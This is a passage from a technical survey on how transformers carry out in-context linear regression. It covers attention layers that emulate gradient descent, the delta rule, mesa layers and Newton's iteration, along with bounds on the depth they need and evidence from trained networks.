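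At each context length, networks with three and seven layers had nearly the same error as three and seven steps of Proposition 2. The match is more impressive because the step sizes were tuned for accuracy, not to match the networks, but two good methods with the same number of steps could have similar errors without doing the same computation. The probes have a similar limitation, since a quantity can be present in the activations without later layers using it. For the deep networks, the results support a gradient-like algorithm with some correction for curvature more than they support any particular update rule.

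The same seven-layer networks also learned in context from labelled regression examples, which they had never trained on. Their error first rose and then fell as the prompt grew. Least squares on the overlapping pairs, including the spurious ones, produced a similar curve, so the error probably rises at first because the networks pair every two neighbouring tokens. Inserting a tuned separator token after each example improved the predictions considerably. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues suggest that spurious pairs may be one cause of the same early rise in language models, though they tested this only on synthetic data.

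### When does training reach the gradient step?

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove part of the answer for one linear attention layer. They study sequences $x_{t+1} = W^* x_t$, where $W^*$ is diagonal and its diagonal entries are random complex numbers of absolute value 1. They train the layer by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The two weight blocks that the construction uses start as multiples of the identity, $a_0 I$ and $b_0 I$, and all other weights start at zero.

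Their condition concerns the distribution of the first element, $x_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates in which at least one coordinate appears to the first power. The average of that product must be zero. Independent coordinates with mean zero satisfy this if their moments up to the sixth are finite. The condition keeps the gradient of every off-diagonal weight at zero, so training changes only the two numbers $a$ and $b$. The loss is not convex in them, but gradient flow still reaches a global minimum, where the layer takes one gradient step from $W = 0$ with step size $ab/(t-1)$. For long training sequences,

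$$ab \to \frac{\mathbb E[x_{1j}^4]}{\mathbb E[x_{1j}^6]} .$$

Reaching the gradient step doesn't guarantee good predictions. If $x_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the limit of $ab$ is $3\sigma^4/15\sigma^6 = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, and Zheng and colleagues prove that each predicted coordinate is on average only one fifth of the true value, however long the context. The reason is that multiplying by $W^*$ rotates each coordinate in the complex plane without changing its size. After many tokens, the gradient step therefore multiplies the correct value of coordinate $j$ by

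$$\frac{x_{1j}^2}{5\sigma^2} .$$

This factor is 0.2 for a coordinate that starts one standard deviation from zero, 0.8 for two and 1.8 for three. No single step size works for all of them, and training favours the large coordinates because they contribute most to the squared error. In the regression task of Garg and colleagues, every example has a fresh input, so the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ approaches the same matrix in every long prompt, and one step size works for all of these prompts.

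One step is enough in the long-context limit if all nonzero coordinates have the same size. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an $x_1$ with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $c$ or $-c$. Their simulations, with 10,000 training sequences of 100 elements in five dimensions, agree with the theory in both the Gaussian and sparse cases.

The data condition also fails if every sequence starts from the vector of all ones. The products then no longer average to zero, so the off-diagonal weights receive gradients. Unless the experimenter blocks those gradients, training converges to something other than a plain gradient step. In simulation, the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which resembles the preconditioned descent of Ahn and colleagues. The theorem covers only one layer and a convenient starting point, so it explains little about how the deeper networks above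 acquired their algorithms.

### Causal kernel descent

Sander and Peyré return to constructions, but with many layers and with softmax attention among the options. They start from ordinary gradient descent on the least-squares loss and follow the predictions $u_t$ instead of the matrix:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t - \eta \sum_{s=1}^{T-1} \mathcal K(x_t, x_s)\,(u_s - x_{s+1}) .$$

The kernel $\mathcal K$ is either the inner product $x_t \cdot x_s$ or its exponential. This update isn't causal, since position $t$ uses the whole sequence, including its own answer $x_{t+1}$. Their causal version removes everything that the position cannot know:

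$$u_t \leftarrow u_t - \eta\,\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathcal K(x_t, x_s)\,u_s \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \mathcal K(x_t, x_s)\,x_{s+1}\Bigr).$$

One attention head computes each sum. Each position's update uses only the predictions from the previous layer, so all positions can update in parallel, which keeps transformers fast to train.

The first sum includes the position's own prediction, but the second has no matching label. Unlike in von Oswald and colleagues' original layer, this does no damage. Setting the change to zero, with the inner product as kernel, gives

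$$u_t = \frac{1}{\lVert x_t \rVert^2} \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} (x_t \cdot x_s)\,(x_{s+1} - u_s),$$

so each prediction is a weighted sum of the errors of earlier predictions. All the tokens have the same length, and this is what a single online pass with step size $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$ would predict for $x_{t+1}$ before receiving it. Depth again leads to the projections of Kaczmarz's method.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the prediction approaches the true next token if the number of layers goes to infinity first and the length of the context second. It covers three cases, all with tokens of length one:

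| Sequence | Attention | Convergence as the context grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_{t+1} = W^* x_t$, with $W^*$ orthogonal | linear | exponential, for almost every $W^*$ and $x_1$ |
| $x_{t+1} = W^* x_t$, with $W^*$ orthogonal | exponential or softmax | proved, without a rate |
| periodic | exponential or softmax | exponential |

The prompt doesn't need to come with ready-made pairs, because Sander and Peyré construct a first layer that uses softmax attention and position codes to put neighbouring elements into one token. Linear and unnormalised exponential attention need only as many layers as tokens. For softmax attention, Sander and Peyré only conjecture that a finite depth is enough if it grows faster than the context length.

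"Exponential" can still be slow. Suppose that $W^*$ rotates the plane by an angle $\theta$. Working through the projections gives a prediction error at position $t$ of

$$\sin\theta\;\lvert\cos\theta\rvert^{\,t-2} .$$

For a rotation of 60 degrees, the error halves with every token. For a rotation of 10 degrees, neighbouring tokens are nearly parallel, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 150 tokens. Least squares would recover either rotation exactly from the first three tokens.

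The theorem also assumes sequences without noise, which Sander and Peyré name as a limitation. This assumption explains why they can present the limiting algorithm as a success while Ding and colleagues describe the same algorithm as not optimal. Training can still improve on the algorithm. Sander and Peyré built a six-layer softmax network with the weights from the theorem and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 tokens in 15 dimensions. Beyond about 20 tokens, the tuned network had a lower error than the construction with infinitely many layers.

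### Layers with the learning rule built in

All these networks need several attention layers to imitate an iterative algorithm. Another approach is to change the layer so that it runs the algorithm along the sequence, one token at a time. Linear attention already allows this. Schlag and colleagues regrouped its terms so that the output at position $t$ is $W_t q_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of $v_s k_s^\top$ over all positions up to $t$. The layer can therefore process the sequence recurrently, keeping only the matrix $W_t$ and adding one term to it per token.

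Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, derive this recurrence and several newer ones from a common template. Each token supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, which define a regression loss, and the layer changes its state to reduce that loss. Without the optional gates, four of the updates are:

| Layer | Update of the state |
| --- | --- |
| Causal linear attention | $W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta\, v_t k_t^\top$ |
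| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | $W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$ |
| Test-time training | $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \beta \sum_{s \in \text{chunk}} \nabla \ell_s(\theta_{\text{old}})$ |
| Mesa layer | $W_t = \arg\min_W\ \frac12\sum_{s \le t} \lVert v_s - W k_s \rVert^2 + \frac12 \mathrm{Tr}(W \Lambda W^\top)$ |

The term $v_t k_t^\top$ in the first row is the negative gradient of the squared error at $W = 0$. Linear attention adds up these terms, all computed at the starting weights, so its updates don't depend on how well the current $W$ already fits. The delta rule instead computes each new gradient at $W_{t-1}$.

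*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun et al., 2024) generalises this in two ways with test-time-training layers. The state $\theta$ can be the weights of a small neural network with a hidden layer instead of a matrix. The layer also updates $\theta$ once per chunk of tokens, using gradients taken at the weights from the end of the previous chunk. With a linear model, the layer is equivalent to the delta rule when each chunk is one token, and to linear attention when a single chunk covers the whole prompt.

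At every token, the mesa layer solves the regularised least-squares problem for the sequence so far, rather than taking gradient steps on the newest pair. The matrix $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is very strong, the solution is close to a small multiple of the linear attention sum, so linear attention is a limiting case of the mesa layer.

In the running example, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2 and the values are the labels 3 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, both linear attention and the delta rule move from 0 to 0.3 on the first example. On the second, linear attention adds $0.1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 0.4$ and reaches 0.7. The delta rule subtracts the current prediction of 0.6 from the label, adds $0.1 \cdot 1.4 \cdot 2 = 0.28$ and reaches 0.58. The difference between the layers becomes clearer if the prompt repeats the two examples:

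| Times both examples have appeared | Linear attention | Delta rule | Test-time training, linear model, chunks of two | Mesa layer, $\Lambda = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| Limit | no limit | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Linear attention adds 0.7 to its slope each repetition, so it passes the least-squares slope and keeps growing. The delta rule corrects itself but ends up in a cycle, where its slope is 1.26 each time it processes $(2, 2)$. Test-time training with chunks of two takes one full-batch step per repetition, so it follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent.

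Practical versions add gates that the layer computes from each token. An input gate sets $\beta$, and a forget gate multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, which keeps the linear attention sum from growing without bound. Other designs change the step itself. Longhorn, one of the layers that von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues compare, minimises the error on the newest pair plus the squared distance from the old weights. For a single gate value $\beta$, this gives the delta rule with step size

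$$\frac{\beta}{1 + \beta\,\lVert k_t \rVert^2} .$$

As $\beta$ grows, the step approaches $1/\lVert k_t \rVert^2$, the step size of a full Kaczmarz projection. Titans adds momentum to test-time training, and Atlas fits the most recent window of tokens with an approximate second-order method.

### Exact least squares in a language model

The first version of the mesa layer, from 2023, updated its inverse matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula, as Akyürek and colleagues' second construction does. On the synthetic sequences, a two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa layer did better than the seven-layer softmax transformers. But the formula has to run token by token, which makes training slow on modern chips, and it becomes numerically unstable when the layer forgets old tokens. In a language model with about 400 million parameters, training took around ten times as long as with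 the new version. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was also 3.2 points worse, because the old version could not train with forget gates.

The 2025 version keeps two running sums, one of $v_s k_s^\top$ and one of $k_s k_s^\top$. Call them $G_t$ and $H_t$. The output is

$$G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t ,$$

and the layer again works from the right, by transforming the query before it applies $G_t$. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves such systems in far fewer steps than plain descent. The expensive part of each step is a product of $H_t$ with a vector, which is another linear attention sum. The layer can therefore process many positions in parallel and use existing fast code.

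Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, changing only the layer that mixes information between positions. Three groups of benchmark scores show the pattern (higher is better):

| Layer | Reasoning that needs long context | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated linear attention | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
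| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| Mesa layer | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

Exact least squares does best among the recurrent layers in all three columns, but its gains are small compared with the gap between the update rules in the running example. The delta rule without a forget gate does worse than gated linear attention on reasoning. In natural text, what the layer forgets seems to matter about as much as how well it fits what it keeps.

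Softmax attention is much better at recall because it keeps every earlier key and value, while the recurrent layers compress them into fixed-size matrices. Most of the recurrent models predict roughly the first 64 tokens of a text better than the transformer does. The mesa model's advantage lasts beyond 512 tokens, but the transformer is better at later positions.

The mesa layer's main drawback is the extra computation at inference. By default, it runs 30 conjugate gradient steps per token. A stopping rule cuts the average to about 9 without hurting predictions, because many heads have easy problems to solve. But in nearly every layer, one or two heads need more steps as the context grows. These heads often discard almost none of the earlier context, so von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues suggest using the parallel solver only for training and returning to the Sherman–Morrison recursion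 at inference.

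## How many layers, heads and dimensions does each construction need?

Unlike the mesa layer, a standard transformer needs separate layers for its steps, and the constructions differ widely in how many layers they use. The table compares them for $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs. Zhang and Cao's classification layer represents the softmax results.

| | Akyürek and colleagues | von Oswald and colleagues | Ding and colleagues, masked | Bai and colleagues, encoder | Bai and colleagues, decoder | Zhang and Cao |
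| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | causal | full attention | causal | full attention | causal | full attention among examples |
| Attention | softmax | linear | linear | ReLU | ReLU | softmax |
| Where the estimate is | $w$ in one token, copied to the right | residuals in all tokens | residuals in all tokens | $w$ in every token | $w$ in the predicting token | $w$ in the last token |
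| Examples per step | one | all | those up to each position | all | all before the predicting token | all |
| Layers per step | 8 or 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | order $d$; order $n+d$ for a whole pass | $d+1$ | $d+1$ | $2d+3$ | order $d$ | order $d$ |
| Heads | 2 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 for squared error | 2 for squared error, 3 for format conversion | 1 |
| Exact? | approximate | exact | exact, but not gradient descent after layer 1 | exact for squared error | exact for squared error | exact |
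| Losses | squared error, ridge | squared error | squared error | smooth losses convex in the prediction | the same | exponential, with normalised steps |

The first column uses Akyürek and colleagues' own count of nine layers and two heads, and Ding and colleagues' own count of eight layers and four heads. The ninth layer only makes a prediction, so a longer pass needs it only for the last example.

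For inputs of dimension $d = 20$, a token has 21 slots if it stores a residual. It has 43 in Bai and colleagues' encoder, which stores the weights $w$. Akyürek and colleagues' operations write to $4d+3 = 83$ slots, not counting position codes and working space for the products. Their Sherman–Morrison update writes to $3d^2+5d+3 = 1{,}303$ slots.

### Depth for 40 examples

At eight layers per example, one pass of single-sample SGD over 40 examples takes 320 layers, and the resulting estimate is not very good. If the inputs are Gaussian in 20 dimensions and the labels are exact, as in Garg and colleagues' task, each example at the best constant step size removes on average $1/22$ of the remaining squared distance to the true $w$, so 40 examples leave about 16% of the initial squared distance. The Sherman–Morrison chain would give the exact ridge solution, but it needs about 560 layers because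 it uses fourteen operations per example.

The depth of full-batch descent depends on the number of steps. By the bound from the first section, $t$ steps shrink the squared distance to the minimiser to at most $e^{-t/\kappa}$ of its initial value. If $\kappa = 10$, the bound guarantees a hundredfold cut when $t \ge 10 \ln 100 \approx 46.1$, so 47 steps are enough. Bai and colleagues' decoder uses one layer per step, two to convert the format and one to read out the prediction, for a total of 50. Guo and colleagues' conversion takes only one layer, which reduces the total to 49. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a count of three linear-attention layers for two gradient steps, which fits this pattern.

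A condition number $\kappa$ of 10 is optimistic for Garg and colleagues' task. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, random-matrix theory gives a $\kappa$ of about 34, which raises the bound to 157 steps. With 400 examples, $\kappa$ falls to about 2.5 and 12 steps are enough. Full-batch descent therefore needs fewer layers as examples are added, whereas the single-sample chain needs more, reaching 3,200 at 400 examples.

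These depths are all upper bounds, and some are loose. The exponential bound covers any smooth, strongly convex risk. For squared error, a step multiplies the gap in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so we can choose $\eta$ to make the gap shrink at the same rate in the steepest and flattest directions. The hundredfold reduction then takes 12 steps instead of 47 for $\kappa = 10$, and 40 instead of 157 for $\kappa = 34$.

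Ding and colleagues' masked stack has no comparable figure because it does not approach the least-squares solution. However, it needs relatively few layers to run an online pass, since 40 can be enough for 40 examples if their inputs have equal length.

### Accuracy, noise and other losses

Bai and colleagues also work out how the size of their encoder depends on the allowed error $\epsilon$:

| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | What $\epsilon$ measures |
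| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression | order $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ | at most 3 | error in the prediction |
| Logistic regression | order $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ | order $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms | error in the predicted probability |
| Lasso | order $1/\epsilon$ | at most 2 | excess of the penalised risk |

Halving the error adds a fixed number of layers for ridge regression but doubles the depth for the Lasso. The Lasso bound is weaker because it allows the risk to be flat in some directions. The construction for logistic regression mainly needs extra heads.

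With noisy labels, extra layers help little once the optimization error is below the error due to noise. For noise level $\sigma$, Bai and colleagues show that order $\kappa\log(\kappa n/\sigma)$ layers bring the expected squared error within about $d\sigma^2/n$ of the best linear predictor's, up to logarithmic factors. In general, no method achieves a better rate.

In their theory, deeper networks also need more training data. Their bound on the excess loss after pretraining is proportional to the number of layers and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training prompts, so a network with twice as many layers needs four times as many prompts for the same guarantee.

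### A different step size in each layer

The cheapest way to reduce depth is to give each layer its own step size. After $L$ steps, the gap in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ has shrunk by the factor

$$(1 - \eta_1\lambda)(1 - \eta_2\lambda)\cdots(1 - \eta_L\lambda).$$

This is a polynomial in $\lambda$ that equals 1 at $\lambda = 0$, and the step sizes determine its zeros. Chebyshev polynomials give the zeros that keep it smallest over the whole range of curvatures. For curvatures between 1 and 10, five steps of sizes 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.82 shrink every gap to 7.6% or less of its original size, which cuts the squared distance more than a hundredfold. The last two steps exceed 0.2, the limit for a constant step size. They enlarge the gap in the steepest directions, but the first three steps have already made it small enough there.

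*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) uses Chebyshev polynomials in this way to prove that a linear transformer with a restricted form of attention needs a depth of only

$$O\bigl(\sqrt{\kappa}\,\ln(1/\epsilon)\bigr).$$

Gradient descent with a constant step size needs order $\kappa \ln(1/\epsilon)$.

The method also works in a decoder that stores $w$, because it changes only the size of each step. With $\kappa = 10$, the decoder needs five layers for the steps and three for conversion and readout, making eight in total. Bai and colleagues' theorem about error accumulation doesn't cover the two large steps, but their heads for squared error introduce no approximation error that could accumulate.

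### Newton's iteration

Second-order methods need fewer steps still when the required accuracy is high. The least-squares solution is $S^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$ with $S = XX^\top$, so a network can solve the problem by inverting $S$. Newton's iteration does this with multiplications alone. Starting from a small multiple of $S$, it repeats

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(2I - S M_t).$$

Substituting this into $I - SM_{t+1}$ gives $(I - SM_t)^2$, so each iteration squares the remaining error. In the running example, $S = 5$. If $M_0 = 0.1$, the next three values are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, which approach 0.2. Multiplying $M_0$ and these three values by 7 gives slopes of 0.7, 1.05, 1.3125 and 1.3945, the same slopes that ordinary gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

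*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) implements $T$ Newton iterations with $T + 3$ layers of linear attention, two heads per layer and a width of $4d+3$. The three extra layers form $S$ and carry out the final multiplications. An iteration fits in one layer because linear attention multiplies three matrices. If token $j$ holds column $j$ of both $M$ and $S$, one head can use the columns of $M$ as values and queries and the columns of $S$ as keys, which yields $MSM$. The other head supplies the second copy of $M$. An earlier looped design needed thirteen layers for one iteration. According to Giannou and colleagues, Fu and colleagues had already found a construction with order $T$ layers and a width of order $d$ in 2023.

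The next table gives the number of steps that guarantees a given reduction in the squared distance, whatever the direction of the error. The last three rows use the best constants for each method.

| Method | $\kappa = 10$, cut of $10^2$ | $\kappa = 10$, cut of $10^{12}$ | $\kappa = 100$, cut of $10^2$ | $\kappa = 100$, cut of $10^{12}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, by the bound $e^{-t/\kappa}$ | 47 | 277 | 461 | 2,764 |
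| Gradient descent, best constant step | 12 | 69 | 116 | 691 |
| Gradient descent, one step size per layer | 5 | 23 | 15 | 73 |
| Newton's iteration | 7 | 10 | 14 | 17 |

Newton's iteration needs far fewer layers than gradient descent with varying step sizes to reach many correct digits. To cut the error a hundredfold, the two methods need about the same number of layers, and gradient descent needs a narrower network.

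It also suits a decoder better. Giannou and colleagues' construction depends on having no attention mask. Each token updates its column of $M$ by reading the columns in all the other tokens, so a causal mask would leave the early columns wrong. The same problem affects von Oswald and colleagues' GD++, which changes every input using all the other inputs. A decoder could store the whole matrix in its last token, but this takes 400 numbers for 20-dimensional inputs. Multiplying two matrices inside one token also requires a feed-forward network, as in Akyürek and colleagues' mul operation.

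For logistic regression, Giannou and colleagues approximate Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix changes with $w$, so the network has to invert a new one at every step. Each step takes $11 + 2k$ layers, where $k$ grows with $\log\kappa$ and $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$, and $\epsilon$ is the error per step. The method needs only order $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, so the network stays shallow, but its width grows like $1/\epsilon^4$. The final distance to the minimiser is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving that distance multiplies the width by 256. This makes the result mainly of theoretical interest.

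### How shallow can a network be?

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* also proves that, in its restricted model, the required depth grows at least like $\sqrt\kappa$, so Chebyshev step sizes are essentially the best choice there. The reason is easiest to see when the layers read unchanged examples. Each layer then multiplies by $XX^\top$ once, so $L$ layers give a polynomial of degree $L$ in the curvature, and no such polynomial does better than Chebyshev's.

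Newton's iteration avoids this limit by multiplying computed matrices together. Giannou and colleagues note that linear attention can produce the third power of a matrix in one layer and the ninth in two. This tripling still implies a lower bound on the number of layers. Suppose we multiply every input and label in the prompt by a number $s$. The correct $w$ stays the same, the curvature changes by a factor of $s^2$, and the network's prediction is a polynomial in $s$ of degree at most $3^L$. At $s = 0$ the prompt contains no information about $w$, so the part of the prediction that depends on $w$ must start at zero, but to be accurate it must also stay nearly constant over the whole range of curvatures.

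For curvatures between 1 and 10 and a relative error of at most 10%, Chebyshev's result requires degree 5 in $s^2$, or degree 10 in $s$, but two layers reach only degree 9. So a network of linear attention alone needs at least three layers, regardless of how many heads and slots it has or whether it has a mask. For curvatures between 1 and 100, it needs at least four. The bound grows only like $\log\kappa$, as does the depth of Newton's iteration. None of these papers shows whether a causally masked stack with a width of order $d$ can achieve the same logarithmic depth.

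Layer normalisation and softmax both involve division, which is not a polynomial operation, so networks that use them can get below this bound. For example, Hagiwara's network for one-variable regression needs two layers regardless of the curvature.

### Reusing one layer

The first $L$ layers of Bai and colleagues' construction are identical, so a looped network can store one layer and apply it $L$ times. With two heads and 43 slots, that layer has about 11,000 weights, most of them zero, while 47 separate copies would have about 520,000.

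Looping reduces the number of weights but not the running time, since the layer still has to run once per step. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues' looped program runs its 13 layers ten times per example, so a pass over 40 examples requires 5,200 layer evaluations.

A loop also can't give each step its own size unless the network tracks the current step. Momentum avoids this problem by adding a fixed fraction of the last change in $w$ at each step, which requires the token to store the previous weight vector as well as the current one. With suitable constants, the number of steps again grows like $\sqrt\kappa$, but the token needs $d$ more slots.

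### Writing the weights into the output

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) shows how a single layer of linear attention can take many gradient steps by using chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate results before the answer. Here the intermediate results are weight vectors. The model takes each output as input when it generates the next, so it can use the same layer repeatedly.

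The prompt consists of the examples followed by a token that holds the starting vector $w_0$ and the constant 1. The layer computes one full-batch step at this last token, appends the new vector to the sequence, and runs again on the longer sequence. It uses the same arithmetic as the linear-attention decoder that stores $w$, so a causal mask is harmless here too. Earlier weight vectors don't interfere because their example slots are empty.

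Huang and colleagues prove that without the extra tokens, the best such layer takes a single gradient step from zero with step size $n/(n+d+1)$. For Gaussian inputs, this leaves on average a fraction

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$$

of the squared distance to the true $w$. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, that is 34%. If the layer writes out about 40 vectors, a well-chosen constant step size leaves about 1% or less, by the estimate for $\kappa = 34$ above.

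The lower bounds on depth limit only a single pass through the network, so a decoder can take more steps by making more passes. It can take up to as many steps as its number of step layers times its number of passes. For example, a decoder with eight step layers could take 40 steps in five passes, writing out an intermediate vector after each of the first four.

Huang and colleagues also prove that gradient flow finds suitable weights for the network under mild assumptions. However, during training the network receives the correct sequence of weight vectors for every prompt, computed in advance by gradient descent, and only has to learn to predict the next one.

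*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) extends the same kind of multi-step descent by generating several random chains for one prompt and averaging their final weight vectors. It proves that, for one way of randomising the chains, this can prevent overfitting to noisy labels. The chains don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel without adding sequential steps.

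In Huang and colleagues' construction, each token the transformer writes is a vector of real numbers, which it reads back without rounding. A language model writes discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it would have to write out a 20-dimensional weight vector as digits and read them back before the next step.

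## Do trained transformers use these constructions?

The evidence is clearest for the smallest network, a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression prompts and compared it with the one they had built by hand. Each prompt had ten examples in joined tokens, with ten-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and exact labels from a Gaussian $w$. Every training step used new prompts, and the loss included only the prediction for the query. They chose the constructed layer's step size by searching over 10,000 prompts.

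### A single linear layer

On 10,000 validation prompts, the two layers made nearly the same predictions. Their implied weight vectors, found by differentiating the prediction with respect to the query, were also nearly the same.

Networks with the same outputs may still compute them differently, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained and constructed layers in other ways. They corrected for scale and averaged the two layers' weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either layer alone. When they applied each layer repeatedly with damped updates, the loss fell along the same curve. When they changed the range of the inputs or the size of $w$, the errors of the two layers grew together.

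Changing the input range is a good test because a fixed step size fails in a recognisable way. A short calculation for their data shows that the best single step removes only about half of the squared error. Doubling the range makes the curvature four times as large, so the same step overshoots and the squared error becomes about five times that of always predicting zero. Least squares would still recover $w$ exactly from ten linearly independent examples, so the trained layer's failure is evidence that it takes a gradient step.

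### Why the best layer takes a gradient step

A linear attention layer has few alternatives. When it reads joined tokens, it can only form averages of products of their entries, which are $x_i x_i^\top$, $y_i x_i$ and $y_i^2$. If $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the first and last of these carry no information about the sign of the answer and only add error. The best prediction therefore has the form

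$$\Bigl(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} A\, x_{\text{query}},$$

which is one preconditioned gradient step from zero. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, exact labels and a standard Gaussian $w$, minimising the expected squared error gives

$$A = \Bigl[\Bigl(1 + \frac1n\Bigr)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda}{n}\, I\Bigr]^{-1}.$$

Ahn and colleagues prove that a preconditioned step is optimal for data of this kind. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow reaches the optimum from a suitable starting point, even though the training loss isn't convex. Mahankali and colleagues (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, show that a plain step is enough when the inputs have equal variance in all directions.

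When $\Lambda = I$, the formula reduces to the step size $n/(n+d+1)$ that Huang and colleagues found. With two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and 1/16 and 40 examples, $A$ multiplies the gradient by 0.95 in the first direction and 11.0 in the second. For very long prompts, the factors would be 1 and 16. The layer amplifies the low-variance direction less on short prompts because averaging over fewer examples is noisier.

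These theorems explain the match in the experiment and make it less surprising. Any well-trained layer of this form has to end up near a gradient step, because no such layer can do better than a gradient step.

### Several linear layers

Plain gradient descent no longer describes deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network that applied one set of weights twice, and a five-layer network with separate weights for each layer. Both performed better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, matched both networks almost perfectly, including on inputs and weight vectors outside the training range.

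Fitting GD++ to the five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. These adjustable constants help GD++ fit, but the weight products in five such layers contain 1,210 numbers, so a description with ten is still a strong simplification. The single layer showed no trace of GD++, which makes sense because a change to the inputs only helps a later layer.

Averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked for the two-layer network. For the five-layer network, it raised the loss, at least with the simple scale correction that had worked for one layer, so the weight-level evidence is weaker there. Networks with softmax attention and layer normalisation matched gradient descent less closely.

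Von Oswald and colleagues also trained two attention layers on sequences that alternated input and label tokens. The final loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, which suggests that the first layer only joined inputs with their labels. Shortly before the loss dropped, that layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. Training took about ten times as long as when each token held both an input and its label, and it failed unless the first layer used softmax. The first layer copied from later tokens to earlier ones, which a decoder can't do, so this network isn't a model of a decoder.

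A network that takes these steps has the squared error built into its weights. It would need different weights to descend on the absolute error, so it doesn't contain a general routine for gradient descent. Whether to call it an optimiser therefore depends on whether an optimiser must be able to work with different objectives. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

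### Decoders that match least squares

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary decoders on the regression task with Gaussian inputs and weights. They searched over depth, width and number of heads, and chose 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. Training took 500,000 iterations with 40 examples per prompt. They compared the network's predictions on eight-dimensional problems with those of nearest-neighbour averaging, one pass of single-sample SGD, one full-batch gradient step, ridge regression and least squares.

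Least squares was clearly the closest match to the network's predictions, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest one.

This result rules out some of the constructions as descriptions of the network. Akyürek and colleagues' own gradient chain needs eight layers per example, so it could process only two examples in 16 layers. Ding and colleagues' masked stack approaches an online algorithm that doesn't fit either. After eight examples, that algorithm would still have about a third of the initial squared weight error, while least squares would have none.

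But the comparison does not rule out full-batch gradient descent with many steps, which was not among the candidates. Starting from zero, it also converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, because every step adds a combination of the inputs. A match with least squares therefore shows which solution the model reaches, but very little about the steps it takes to reach it.

If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each coordinate of $w$ has variance $\tau^2$, the best possible prediction is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The network's predictions followed this rule for every noise level and prior variance that Akyürek and colleagues tried. Since training minimises squared error, any sufficiently capable network should approach this prediction, whatever algorithm it uses.

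### Shallower decoders

The results for smaller networks give a better idea of the computation. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth, using problems without noise and with fewer examples than dimensions, the closest textbook method changed:

| Layers | Closest method |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | one full-batch gradient step, though the fit is poor |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

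Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares have been described as distinct phases, but a single iterative method could produce the same sequence. In a direction where the risk has curvature $c$, $t$ gradient steps from zero recover a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta c)^t$ of the least-squares solution, and ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ recovers $c/(c+\lambda)$. Both methods recover more of the solution in directions of higher curvature, so gradient descent that stops early closely resembles ridge regression. With more steps, it approaches least squares.

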